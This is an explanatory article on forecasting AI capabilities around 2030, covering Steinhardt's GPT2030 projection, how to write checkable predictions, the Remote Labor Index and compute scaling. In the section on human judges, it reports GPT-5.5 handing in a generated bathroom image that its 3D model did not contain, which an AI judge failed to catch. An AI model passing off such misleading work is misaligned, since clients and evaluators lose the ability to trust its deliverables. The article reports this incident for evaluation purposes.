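# Predicting what AI models will be able to do around 2030, and how to make such predictions checkable

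## What a projection of a future model is, and what it is for

A projection of a future AI model is a forecast of the model's properties, such as which tasks it will do and how well, how fast it will work, how many copies its owner could run at once, and what kinds of data it will be trained on. Most such forecasts concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) described a hypothetical large model from 2030, which he named GPT2030, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He put numbers on several of its properties so that people could later compare them with real models.

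### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. It writes an answer by picking a likely piece, adding it to the end of the text, and repeating. These pieces, called tokens, are short words or fragments of longer ones. Steinhardt assumes four tokens for every three English words.

Nearly all large language models since 2018 use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a token's numbers using those of other tokens, which lets the model connect a pronoun with a name several paragraphs back. The model's response to its input depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

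Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over an enormous amount of text, these adjustments produce a model that can write, translate and program. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

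Running the finished model is called inference. The weights normally don't change during inference, and each new token takes one pass through the network. A developer pays for a training run once but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters like training compute because it has grown fairly regularly and because using more compute has tended to produce more capable models.

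A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, is a broad collection of exam-style questions in subjects from law to physics, and GPT-4 got 86% of them right. Benchmarks let researchers compare models over time, but even a good benchmark stops being useful for measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%.

### Properties, dates and stories

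Much of the public argument about AI's future is about when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) will arrive, but people use the term for quite different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. One requires systems that do most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

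The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review discusses, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap makes sense, because automating all labour requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But the review also treats the gap as a framing effect, which suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

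Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that tend to get confused when a forecast gives a single date: when a system with some ability first exists, when widely used products contain it, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. They doubt that AI will necessarily take so long, because software spreads over the internet almost at once. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

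A projection of properties mostly concerns the first of those moments. It also avoids the word "AGI". People who disagree about whether GPT2030 would count as AGI can still agree on how many words a minute it produces.

A narrative scenario, by contrast, tells a sequence of events, such as a company finishing a powerful model, a rival stealing it, and a government intervening. Scenarios can cover what a list of properties leaves out, such as how people react to one another, and Sarma and colleagues think they may be especially useful for imagining breaks from a trend. But each added event makes the whole story less likely, and when one event turns out wrong, it can be hard to tell how much of the rest still holds. A wrong number in a projection is easier to isolate. For example, Steinhardt could be badly wrong about speed and still be right about mathematics.

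### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt started from the observation that AI progress keeps surprising people. GPT-4 surprised many, and in 2022 the mathematical ability of a model called Minerva surprised him and many competitive forecasters. He blamed what he calls zeroth-order forecasting, which means looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecast measures how fast the field has been moving, extends that rate, and then adjusts for reasons why progress might slow down or speed up. The names come from mathematics, where a zeroth-order approximation of a curve uses only its present height and a first-order one also uses its slope.

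He argues against the zeroth-order habit because our sense of what is reasonable is prone to bias and, in a fast-moving field, will come out too low. Suppose a quantity doubles every year. Between 2023 and 2030 it grows 128-fold. Someone who looks at the 2023 figure and allows for a tenfold improvement probably feels generous, but their guess is too low by a factor of nearly thirteen. If the quantity grew by 3% a year instead, the same guess would be far too high, so the direction of the error depends on the pace of the field.

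Extending a rate gives wrong projections if the trend changes. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and developers have a limited supply of written text to train on, so the method includes the adjustment step. For GPT2030, Steinhardt used fitted laws relating model performance to scale, projections of future computing power and data, the pace of improvement on particular benchmarks, and measurements of how fast current models ran. Several of his final figures also rest on judgement. He wrote that after more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chips, he mostly concluded that he was very uncertain how speed would develop.

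He does say in a footnote that the zeroth-order forecast helps a lot if done right, which means at least knowing the real state of the art. He thinks many people who were astonished by ChatGPT would already have been impressed by a model that OpenAI offered through a less friendly interface.

### The five properties of GPT2030

The projection describes a large model with the abilities, speed and computing resources that Steinhardt expected language models to have in 2030. It measures work in human-equivalent years. One such year is the amount of text a person would think in a year at 380 words a minute, day and night, which is about 200 million words.

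- **Skill at particular tasks.** GPT2030 would likely be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and potentially at protein engineering. Steinhardt also expected it to beat people at recalling facts and at finding patterns in very large bodies of text.
- **Speed.** It would produce words 5 times as fast as a person thinks, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. Its owner could raise this to 125 times by paying five times more for each arithmetic operation.
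- **Parallel copies.** The organisation that trained it would have enough computing power to run copies that together do 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At 5 times human speed, they could finish that work in 2.4 months.
- **Shared learning.** Because all copies have the same weights, whatever one copy learns can go to all the others. Steinhardt estimated 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a single day.
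- **New kinds of data.** Developers would train it on more than text and images, possibly on molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images or brain scans. It might then have a strong intuitive grasp of subjects in which people have little experience, and form concepts that people lack.

He preferred to call GPT2030 a "sped-up worker" rather than a very fast human, because it would fail at some things that people find easy and its mix of skills might seem odd. Experiments in the physical world would still take time and money. He also guessed, very roughly, that the model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside correction. If it ran at 5 times human speed, a person would have to check on it every several hours.

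The list describes what such a model could do. Steinhardt's projection barely covers the separate questions of how the model would tend to behave and whether it would reliably do what its operators want.

### Why project at all

Steinhardt would rather people were surprised in 2023 than seven years later, "when the system is already being rolled out", because if the projection is roughly right, a model of this kind will have large effects whatever else is true of it. People surprised by a projection may be embarrassed and have to change their plans, but they still have time to prepare. Many of the useful responses (rewriting insecure software, hiring experts, passing a law) take years, so people who are first surprised at release will have to improvise while the effects are already under way.

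He also proposes that people begin by asking about effects on the scale of a trillion dollars, ten million lives, or a significant disruption to social processes. The projection is meant to direct planners to questions of that size. A planner who starts from a slightly better chatbot will think of slightly better customer service, and may never reach the questions that would take longest to prepare for.

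Properties are more useful than a date for this purpose because one can reason from them to particular effects. "AGI by 2035" doesn't allow this until somebody specifies what the AGI can do. For example, a model that is very good at hacking, runs in many copies, and can check whether an attack has worked could attack large numbers of targets at once. This combination worries Steinhardt more than the skill alone. He reasons similarly about manipulation. A model talking with a million people at once gathers a million hours of experience, or about 114 years, in one hour, and could use it to learn what persuades them. Among the benefits, he expects much faster progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

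The more people repeat a vivid median, the more certain it may seem. "GPT2030" sounds like a product name, and "1.8 million years of work" is easier to remember than the range around it. Steinhardt's ranges run only from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his estimates, so he gave each true value an even chance of lying outside its range. He added that the ranges were probably too narrow, since he had considered only the main line of development. The range for speed includes a model that works at half a person's pace, which would call for rather different preparations from one that works at 20 times a person's pace. Several medians are also less likely to be reached together than any one alone. If speed and the number of copies were independent, the chance that both would reach his median or better would be one in four.

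Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and to avoid optimising around a point estimate. They note that military planners develop responses to plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. That seems a sensible way to use GPT2030, but the probabilities still matter because a government cannot prepare for everything and has to rank its contingencies.

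### Projections in policy

The other doubt is whether anybody acts on a projection. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a forecast such as "a 20 percent chance" whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts of what would happen under a given choice, such as a level of investment or a treaty, and observable triggers for rethinking a plan. One such trigger is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own.

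Some developers plan around the abilities they expect future models to have. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, weighs security projects in its safety roadmap partly by whether they could be ready in time. It is sceptical that isolated networks are feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The forecast used in this planning is closer to a date than to a list of properties.

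The European Union has included forecasting in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, so its forecasting provisions bind only companies that sign it.

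*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for the main dangers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to a model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. As an invented example, a tier for hacking might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without help. The signatory must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

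The Code does call for a date, but for a measurable ability, which is much less vague than "AGI". Another provision is closer to what Steinhardt did. In the report that accompanies a model, the signatory describes at a high level how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in "capabilities and propensities". "Propensities" covers the model's behaviour, which GPT2030 lacks.

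The requirements for the forecast itself are light. A signatory may give its estimate as a probability distribution or as a plain range of time, and a range with no probability attached is hard to grade. Forecasting general trends, such as those in computing power and data, is only one of several methods that a signatory may use to gather information. The measure on timelines also doesn't require signatories to score their earlier estimates. The closest provision is a passage on safety margins, which lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties to allow for.

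On paper, the Code does connect foresight to action. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding, which can include withholding the model from the market. The usefulness of this rule depends on how precisely companies define their tiers. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or clear authority to decide. Without a threshold, nobody can establish that a company has crossed a tier or judge how well it forecast the crossing.

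Someone also has to read the estimates. Signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, unredacted access to their frameworks. The Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting praised the Office's staff but warned that urgent deadlines took up all their time. The experts wrote that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it. Their statement appears with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

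## Writing a prediction that can be checked

Vague wording is a problem in any forecast about AI, as it is in companies' risk tiers. People can grade a forecast only if its author wrote down in advance the conditions that would make it true, which forecasters call resolution criteria.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded public predictions about that year. One person had predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. The highest score was 37.2%, so Taylor marked the prediction false with little comment. Elon Musk had predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marked this "mostly false" and noted that models' uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.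 Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure, but someone who does count lines could reach a different verdict from the same facts.

The clairvoyance test can find such gaps before the event. A prediction passes if someone who can see everything that will happen, but can't read the forecaster's mind, could say whether it comes true without asking what the forecaster meant. A clairvoyant who had seen every program written in September 2025 would still have to ask Amodei whose code counts, whether to measure it in lines, and how to count lines that an AI wrote and a programmer then changed. For the exam score prediction, they might ask only whether the model could use a search engine.

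### The parts of a claim

To pass the test, a claim normally has to specify eight things, starting with which system counts. "AI" could mean a product anyone can buy, an unreleased model, or several models working together. The choice can shift the date a prediction comes true by months. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 but released it in March 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 wager on AI progress, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, accepted results from any model or group of models.

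The task needs a description that a stranger could apply. For a benchmark, the description should include a rule about leaked questions, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded such results.

A checkable prediction also specifies the test setup, meaning the tools, prompts, time and spending the model is allowed. Taylor records a later bet by Besiroglu that within five years AI would be able to write number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Without the spending limit, he could have won with a system that nobody would pay to use.

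A threshold needs a number and a statement of what the number measures. One condition in the 2022 bet required a score above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which is harder than averaging 80%. GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but Barnett still doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject. For a physical task, the forecaster also has to say whether one success is enough. Barnett and Besiroglu required a dishwashing robot to fail in fewer than 1% of its trials, and they would not accept videos that did not report how often the robot malfunctioned.

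A prediction that uses a phrase such as "human level" needs to specify the comparison group. On MMLU, average human raters get about 35% and experts about 90%, so almost any improvement over GPT-3 could count as reaching human level. The prediction also needs to specify how much time and which tools those people have.

The date in a prediction needs to be tied to a specific event. A laboratory may test a model in December, announce it in January and publish the details in March, so a prediction that a model will reach some capability "by the end of the year" could be true or false depending on which of these events counts.

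The prediction also needs something to settle it, such as a leaderboard, a public document or a person. Michael Druggan, whose bet Taylor also lists, agreed to pay $1,000 if a particular mathematician says on 31 December 2030 that AI has not yet produced any interesting mathematical research. The word "interesting" fails the clairvoyance test by itself, but the bet passes because a clairvoyant could foresee what the mathematician will say. The drawback is that both sides depend on one person's taste.

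Finally, the author needs a rule for what happens if the deciding source closes, changes its method or stops publishing. The rule can name a substitute source or an arbiter, or it can cancel the question. Forecasters tend to skip this rule because the source looks permanent when they write the claim.

### Two of Steinhardt's claims

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. That prediction doesn't specify which mathematicians or which theorems, so he narrows both down in a footnote. He imagines picking five theorem statements at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* and giving them to the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego. He put 50% on GPT2030 solving a larger share of the five than the median faculty member and taking less than the median time on the ones it solves.

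This is much better than "better than most mathematicians". The random draw stops either side from choosing convenient theorems, the comparison group is a real department, the model has to win on both accuracy and speed, and the prediction includes a probability. Still, a clairvoyant would have several questions. Most mathematicians do not work in combinatorics, so how long may they spend on a theorem outside their field? If the median professor solves none of the five, is one success by the model enough? The journal prints proofs with its theorems, so a model might have seen them in training or find them online. The obvious fix is to draw only from papers that appeared after the model's training ended and to switch off web access.

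Five theorems is also a small sample. A model that could prove 30% of the journal's theorems would fail on all five about one time in six. Fifty theorems would give a steadier result but take far more of the professors' time. The most practical weakness is that nobody has committed to running the experiment. If nobody does, people will have to settle the claim by judging what would have happened.

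In his other claim, about physical work, Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model able to autonomously assemble a scale-replica Ferrari would exist in 2030. "General-purpose" excludes a machine built only to assemble model cars, and "autonomously" excludes one that a person steers. For the details he referred readers to a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts of events and later settles the questions. Borrowing a definition saves work and lets readers compare his 40% with other people's forecasts. It also ties the claim to a page he doesn't control, so it is safer to copy the criteria into the claim and date the copy.

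If true, the Ferrari claim is easier to settle than the one about theorems, because a single good demonstration would be enough. A negative answer is harder to establish, because a laboratory might have a capable model and never give it a box of car parts. Most forecasters handle this by predicting a public demonstration by a certain date, which is checkable but slightly different from predicting the ability.

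### Building a claim about freelance work

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will do freelance work well. A clairvoyant couldn't judge this prediction without knowing which work it covers and how well AI must do it. One way to specify both is to use the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from freelance jobs. The prediction then becomes "AI will score at least 80% on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2027". How fully this specifies the prediction depends on how the index works.

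To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average. They added some projects from elsewhere, discarded any that were incomplete or hard to display, and kept 240. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, games, music and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

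Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires conversation with a client, teamwork or physical labour, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because models could already do many of those jobs.

Testers give the AI system the brief and the files, and it must deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare each delivery with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The AI's work may have small flaws if the professional's has similar ones. Individual judgments agreed 94.4% of the time. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate". The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%.

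The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. The testers had also changed the setup. Mazeika and colleagues had capped spending at $30 a project, but in July the cap was $50, or $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model that set the record. Each system had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where the job needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, reviewed each delivery and sent it back for revision. The Center reasonably argues that a weak setup would understate what models can do, but changing the setup means that the rise from 2.5% reflects both better models and better test conditions. A forecast about the models alone would have to keep the setup fixed. For a claim about whether AI can do the work, the best available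 setup within a spending limit seems the better choice.

The claim has to require human judges. The Center also tried using an AI judge, which it tuned to match the human verdicts on older models and then applied to newer ones. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, when human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain, and catching this required opening and inspecting the 3D file.

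Even Fable 5's recorded score on the Remote Labor Index changed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1% in July. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, later listed 15.8%. Differences this small hardly matter at 16%, but they could decide whether a prediction came true if the score were close to its threshold.

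Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, lists 41.3%. The forecaster has to decide whether a developer's announcement can settle the claim or only the leaderboard can. The leaderboard is more independent but may be late, since Scale Labs notes that human grading makes frequent testing difficult.

With these choices made, the claim might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
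| System | Any AI system, released or not, including several models working together, with no human help after it receives the brief |
| Task | All projects in the index's official scoring set; a project that the system did not attempt counts as a failure |
| Test setup | Any tools and any working time, at a cost of no more than $150 a project |
| Threshold | An automation rate of at least 80%, before rounding |
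| Human comparison | The professional's original delivery, with three human judges and a majority verdict |
| Date | Score published by the end of 31 December 2027, Greenwich time |
| Deciding source | The Scale Labs leaderboard |
| If the source disappears | The Center for AI Safety's leaderboard; failing that, a developer's published score if human judges graded it under the same rules; otherwise the question is void |

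Scale Labs says it bases official scores on a private set of 230 projects, and another ten projects are public. Yet published rates such as 8.33% and 6.25% correspond to 20 and 15 projects out of 240. The threshold is therefore 184 successes if only the private set counts, or 192 if all 240 projects do. The author should ask Scale Labs before the deadline which set counts.

Chance also affects the automation rate, and the leaderboard gives no margin of error for it. A system that would succeed on 78% of such work in the long run would reach 80% on a set of 240 about a quarter of the time. If several companies have systems near the threshold, one of them may well cross it by luck. The judging may also become less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every delivery that the judges had passed, which was easy when there were only a handful, and they expect agreement to fall as the AI's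 work gets better. These problems don't make the claim useless, but a score of 81% should persuade people of little more than a score of 79% would.

Trend projection is the way to judge whether a score of 80% is likely. The wording only has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI will agree, on 1 January 2028, on whether the prediction came true.

### How claims fail

Predictions often leave the test setup unspecified. MATH is a benchmark of problems in the style of school mathematics competitions. A record score of 69.6% settled one set of forecasts at the end of June 2023. Soon afterwards, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs, and forecasters disagreed about whether such a result should count. One pointed out that the text of the relevant Metaculus question did not exclude it. Another replied that a comment under a question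 from early 2022 had ruled out calculators and programs. That restriction makes sense because some competition problems become much easier if a solver can have a computer try a thousand options, and the people whose scores served as a comparison had worked without calculators. Both positions are defensible, but a forecaster who had read only the question would not have known about the restriction. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote "using a no-calculator rule" into their condition on MATH and explained what it meant.

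A subtler difference in setup produced a bigger gap in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the "harness", which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that determines its tools and what it retains between requests. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% result cost $19,000 and the 62.7% result cost $26,000, so extra spending doesn't explain the higher score.

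OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9% score. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize published both numbers on the same day. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model works under the same conditions. The adapted one may be a better guide to what a customer would get from the model. The choice of harness decides whether a forecast such as "a model will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" comes true.

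The choice of date can matter just as much. In 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score as of 30 June 2022, and the forecasters' central prediction was 12.7%. On that day Google published a result of 50.3% from its model Minerva, and the forecast became famous as an underestimate. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. Steinhardt reports that the timing was a coincidence. A forecaster can reduce the role of luck by predicting the score on several dates, as his group did for each year to 2025, or by predicting when a score will pass a given level, since a one-day shift in publication then changes the answer by only one day.

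The source needed to check a prediction can disappear within months. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed 421 people about their AI forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, helped analyse the results. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models' powers of persuasion from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers could not settle the question. They might have avoided this by naming a panel in advance to apply OpenAI's old definition if the framework changed. The question also relied on OpenAI to rate itself. Some participants lowered their forecasts on related questions because they expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk, so their answers partly reflected their view of the company's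 incentives.

A question can also be easy to settle and still mislead forecasters if it gives them a wrong baseline. Participants in the same survey forecast the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The organisers supplied a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. A participant who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion from the supplied baseline and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so most of the error did not come from the baseline. Anyone who publishes a baseline should nevertheless give its date and source, because many forecasters will multiply it to get their answer.

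### Seven conditions in one bet

Barnett and Besiroglu's wager had unusually careful criteria, and it still went wrong for them. In April 2022 they were responding to a post whose author thought it more than 30% likely that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline:

- a score above 80% in every MMLU subject;
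- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware worth $1 billion;
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator;
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away;
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took the longer version, which runs to 1 January 2030, and bet $1,500 against $500.

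A bundle like this can be much easier to satisfy than any of its parts. If each of the seven events had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be about 56%, so someone who doubted every item should still have expected to lose the even-money bet. Real conditions are not independent, because the same general progress in AI drives several of them. If all seven happened together or not at all, the chance would fall to 25%. Anyone writing a bundle therefore has to estimate how strongly its conditions are connected, which is harder than estimating the chance of each one.

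A claim that at least two of seven events will happen is only as demanding as the second-easiest event. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. After Minerva set a record on MATH, he downloaded the questions and later estimated that about 80% needed only routine methods. He also learned that a program could pass all the tests in APPS without being correct, and noticed that 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. In a retrospective, he criticised six of the seven conditions and stood by only the dishwashing robot. Reading the test questions for an hour beforehand would probably have saved him more money than any refinement of the criteria.

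Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023. They paid although both deadlines were years away. Barnett thought that he had not yet lost but very probably would, and that a win would come down to a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if events turned out differently. The bet ended by agreement, so nobody had to apply the detailed criteria. Anyone compiling a track record should list a concession separately from a result, because a concession is based on what the loser expects to happen.

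The odds are also an imperfect guide to what the bettors believe. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because, at those stakes, he needed to win only one time in four to break even. Several readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post it answered, since someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still not want to bet at odds that require 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the seven conditions fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who expected dangerous AI soon should think them easy to meet. They disagreed about how the conditions related to the larger question, and no resolution criteria could have settled that.

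### What a narrow claim leaves out

The more exactly an author defines a claim, the less it covers. After losing his bet on benchmarks, for example, Barnett moved his expected date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected a long wait for the effects that people worry about.

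The freelance claim has the same limitation. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index to come with real usefulness. But they note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI can take over whole digital professions. A freelance designer also finds clients, works out what they want and revises the design when they change their minds. An AI developer could also train its models on similar projects, and they might then reach 80% without improving as much on other work.

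The remedy is to write several claims with different weaknesses. A forecaster who cares about freelance work could keep the 80% claim and add one about freelancers' total earnings on a large platform, another about a test in which the client changes the brief halfway through, and a third about the cost of an accepted project. Tracking earnings could reveal a discrepancy that the index score alone would not show. If AI reached 80% and earnings stayed the same, this would suggest that the parts of the job missing from the index matter a great deal, or that clients are slow to switch.

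The AI Digest's survey covered benchmarks, risk ratings, company revenue and public concern. Participants' forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern, which led Epoch AI to ask how well benchmarks reflect wider effects. A set of predictions needs this variety because scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, so five correct forecasts of those scores are weaker evidence of good judgement than five correct forecasts about unrelated things.

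Grading each claim in a set separately also helps. The seven conditions from 2022 were treated as a single bet, so they gave only one result, a loss. A later reader who checked them one at a time found that the benchmark and mathematics conditions had all been met, but the ones about the dishwashing robot and the self-driving Tesla had not.

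## Projecting compute, data and money to 2030

Forecasters have to choose numbers for their predictions, and most projections of AI in 2030 start from inputs, meaning the computing power, data and money that developers will put into a model. Steinhardt's did too, because he had to estimate GPT2030's training compute before he could estimate how many copies its owner could run.

### Why inputs come first

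Training compute has a natural unit and a long record. It has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. Benchmark scores have much shorter records because researchers keep replacing tests that models have mastered.

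Outsiders can also check part of a compute forecast before the model exists, because a company that wants a huge data centre in 2028 has to find land and order chips and electrical equipment years ahead.

Better algorithms and data improve models too. Epoch AI answers this objection by arguing that the most useful new algorithms have been those that let developers make good use of more compute, and that even the transformer did not disrupt the compute trend. This is a good reason to think compute is predictable. But algorithms could still improve faster than usual, which would make models in 2030 more capable than a compute forecast suggests. Such a forecast also can't give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows how much compute that would take, and it doesn't show whether extra compute will keep making models more capable.

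### The compute formula and the Chinchilla law

Forecasters estimate the compute for a training run with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each of its parameters (essentially its weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies that OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens.

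A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal choice is the one that gives the lowest prediction error. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law for this choice and tested it with a model called Chinchilla. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer should increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that ratio into the formula gives

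training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

where N is the number of parameters. Model size and data therefore each grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text. With GPT-3's compute, the best choice would have been about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, so GPT-3 was over three times too large for the amount of text it learned from.

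Developers do not follow the scaling law exactly. Under the law, training compute that grows 4- to 5-fold a year requires datasets that grow 2- to 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI found that language-model datasets had grown 2.7-fold a year. One reason to use extra text is that it lets developers train a smaller model, which costs less to run.

The factor of 6 also assumes that the training text already exists. Steinhardt considered a method in which a model writes 32 attempts at each problem and on average five are good enough to train on. Including the compute used to generate the attempts raises the factor from 6 to about 17. Developers now train a lot on model-generated text, so the formula will probably underestimate the compute used for recent models.

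### From GPT-3 to 10²⁸ FLOP

For GPT2030's training compute, Steinhardt combined two forecasts. Besiroglu, of the wager on AI progress, and colleagues had analysed more than 500 models in 2022 and projected 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. Forecasters on Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷ by the start of 2031. Steinhardt took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

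√(4.7 × 10²⁸ × 2.3 × 10²⁷) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁸

The geometric mean makes more sense than an ordinary average for quantities that grow by multiplication. An ordinary average would have been 2.5 × 10²⁸, almost all of it from the larger forecast.

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP uses about 32,000 times GPT-3's compute. The square root of 32,000 is about 180, so the compute-optimal model would have 180 times as many parameters and tokens as a compute-optimal GPT-3, or about 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. (Multiplying GPT-3's actual size by 180 would give 31 trillion parameters, which is too many because GPT-3 was oversized to begin with.)

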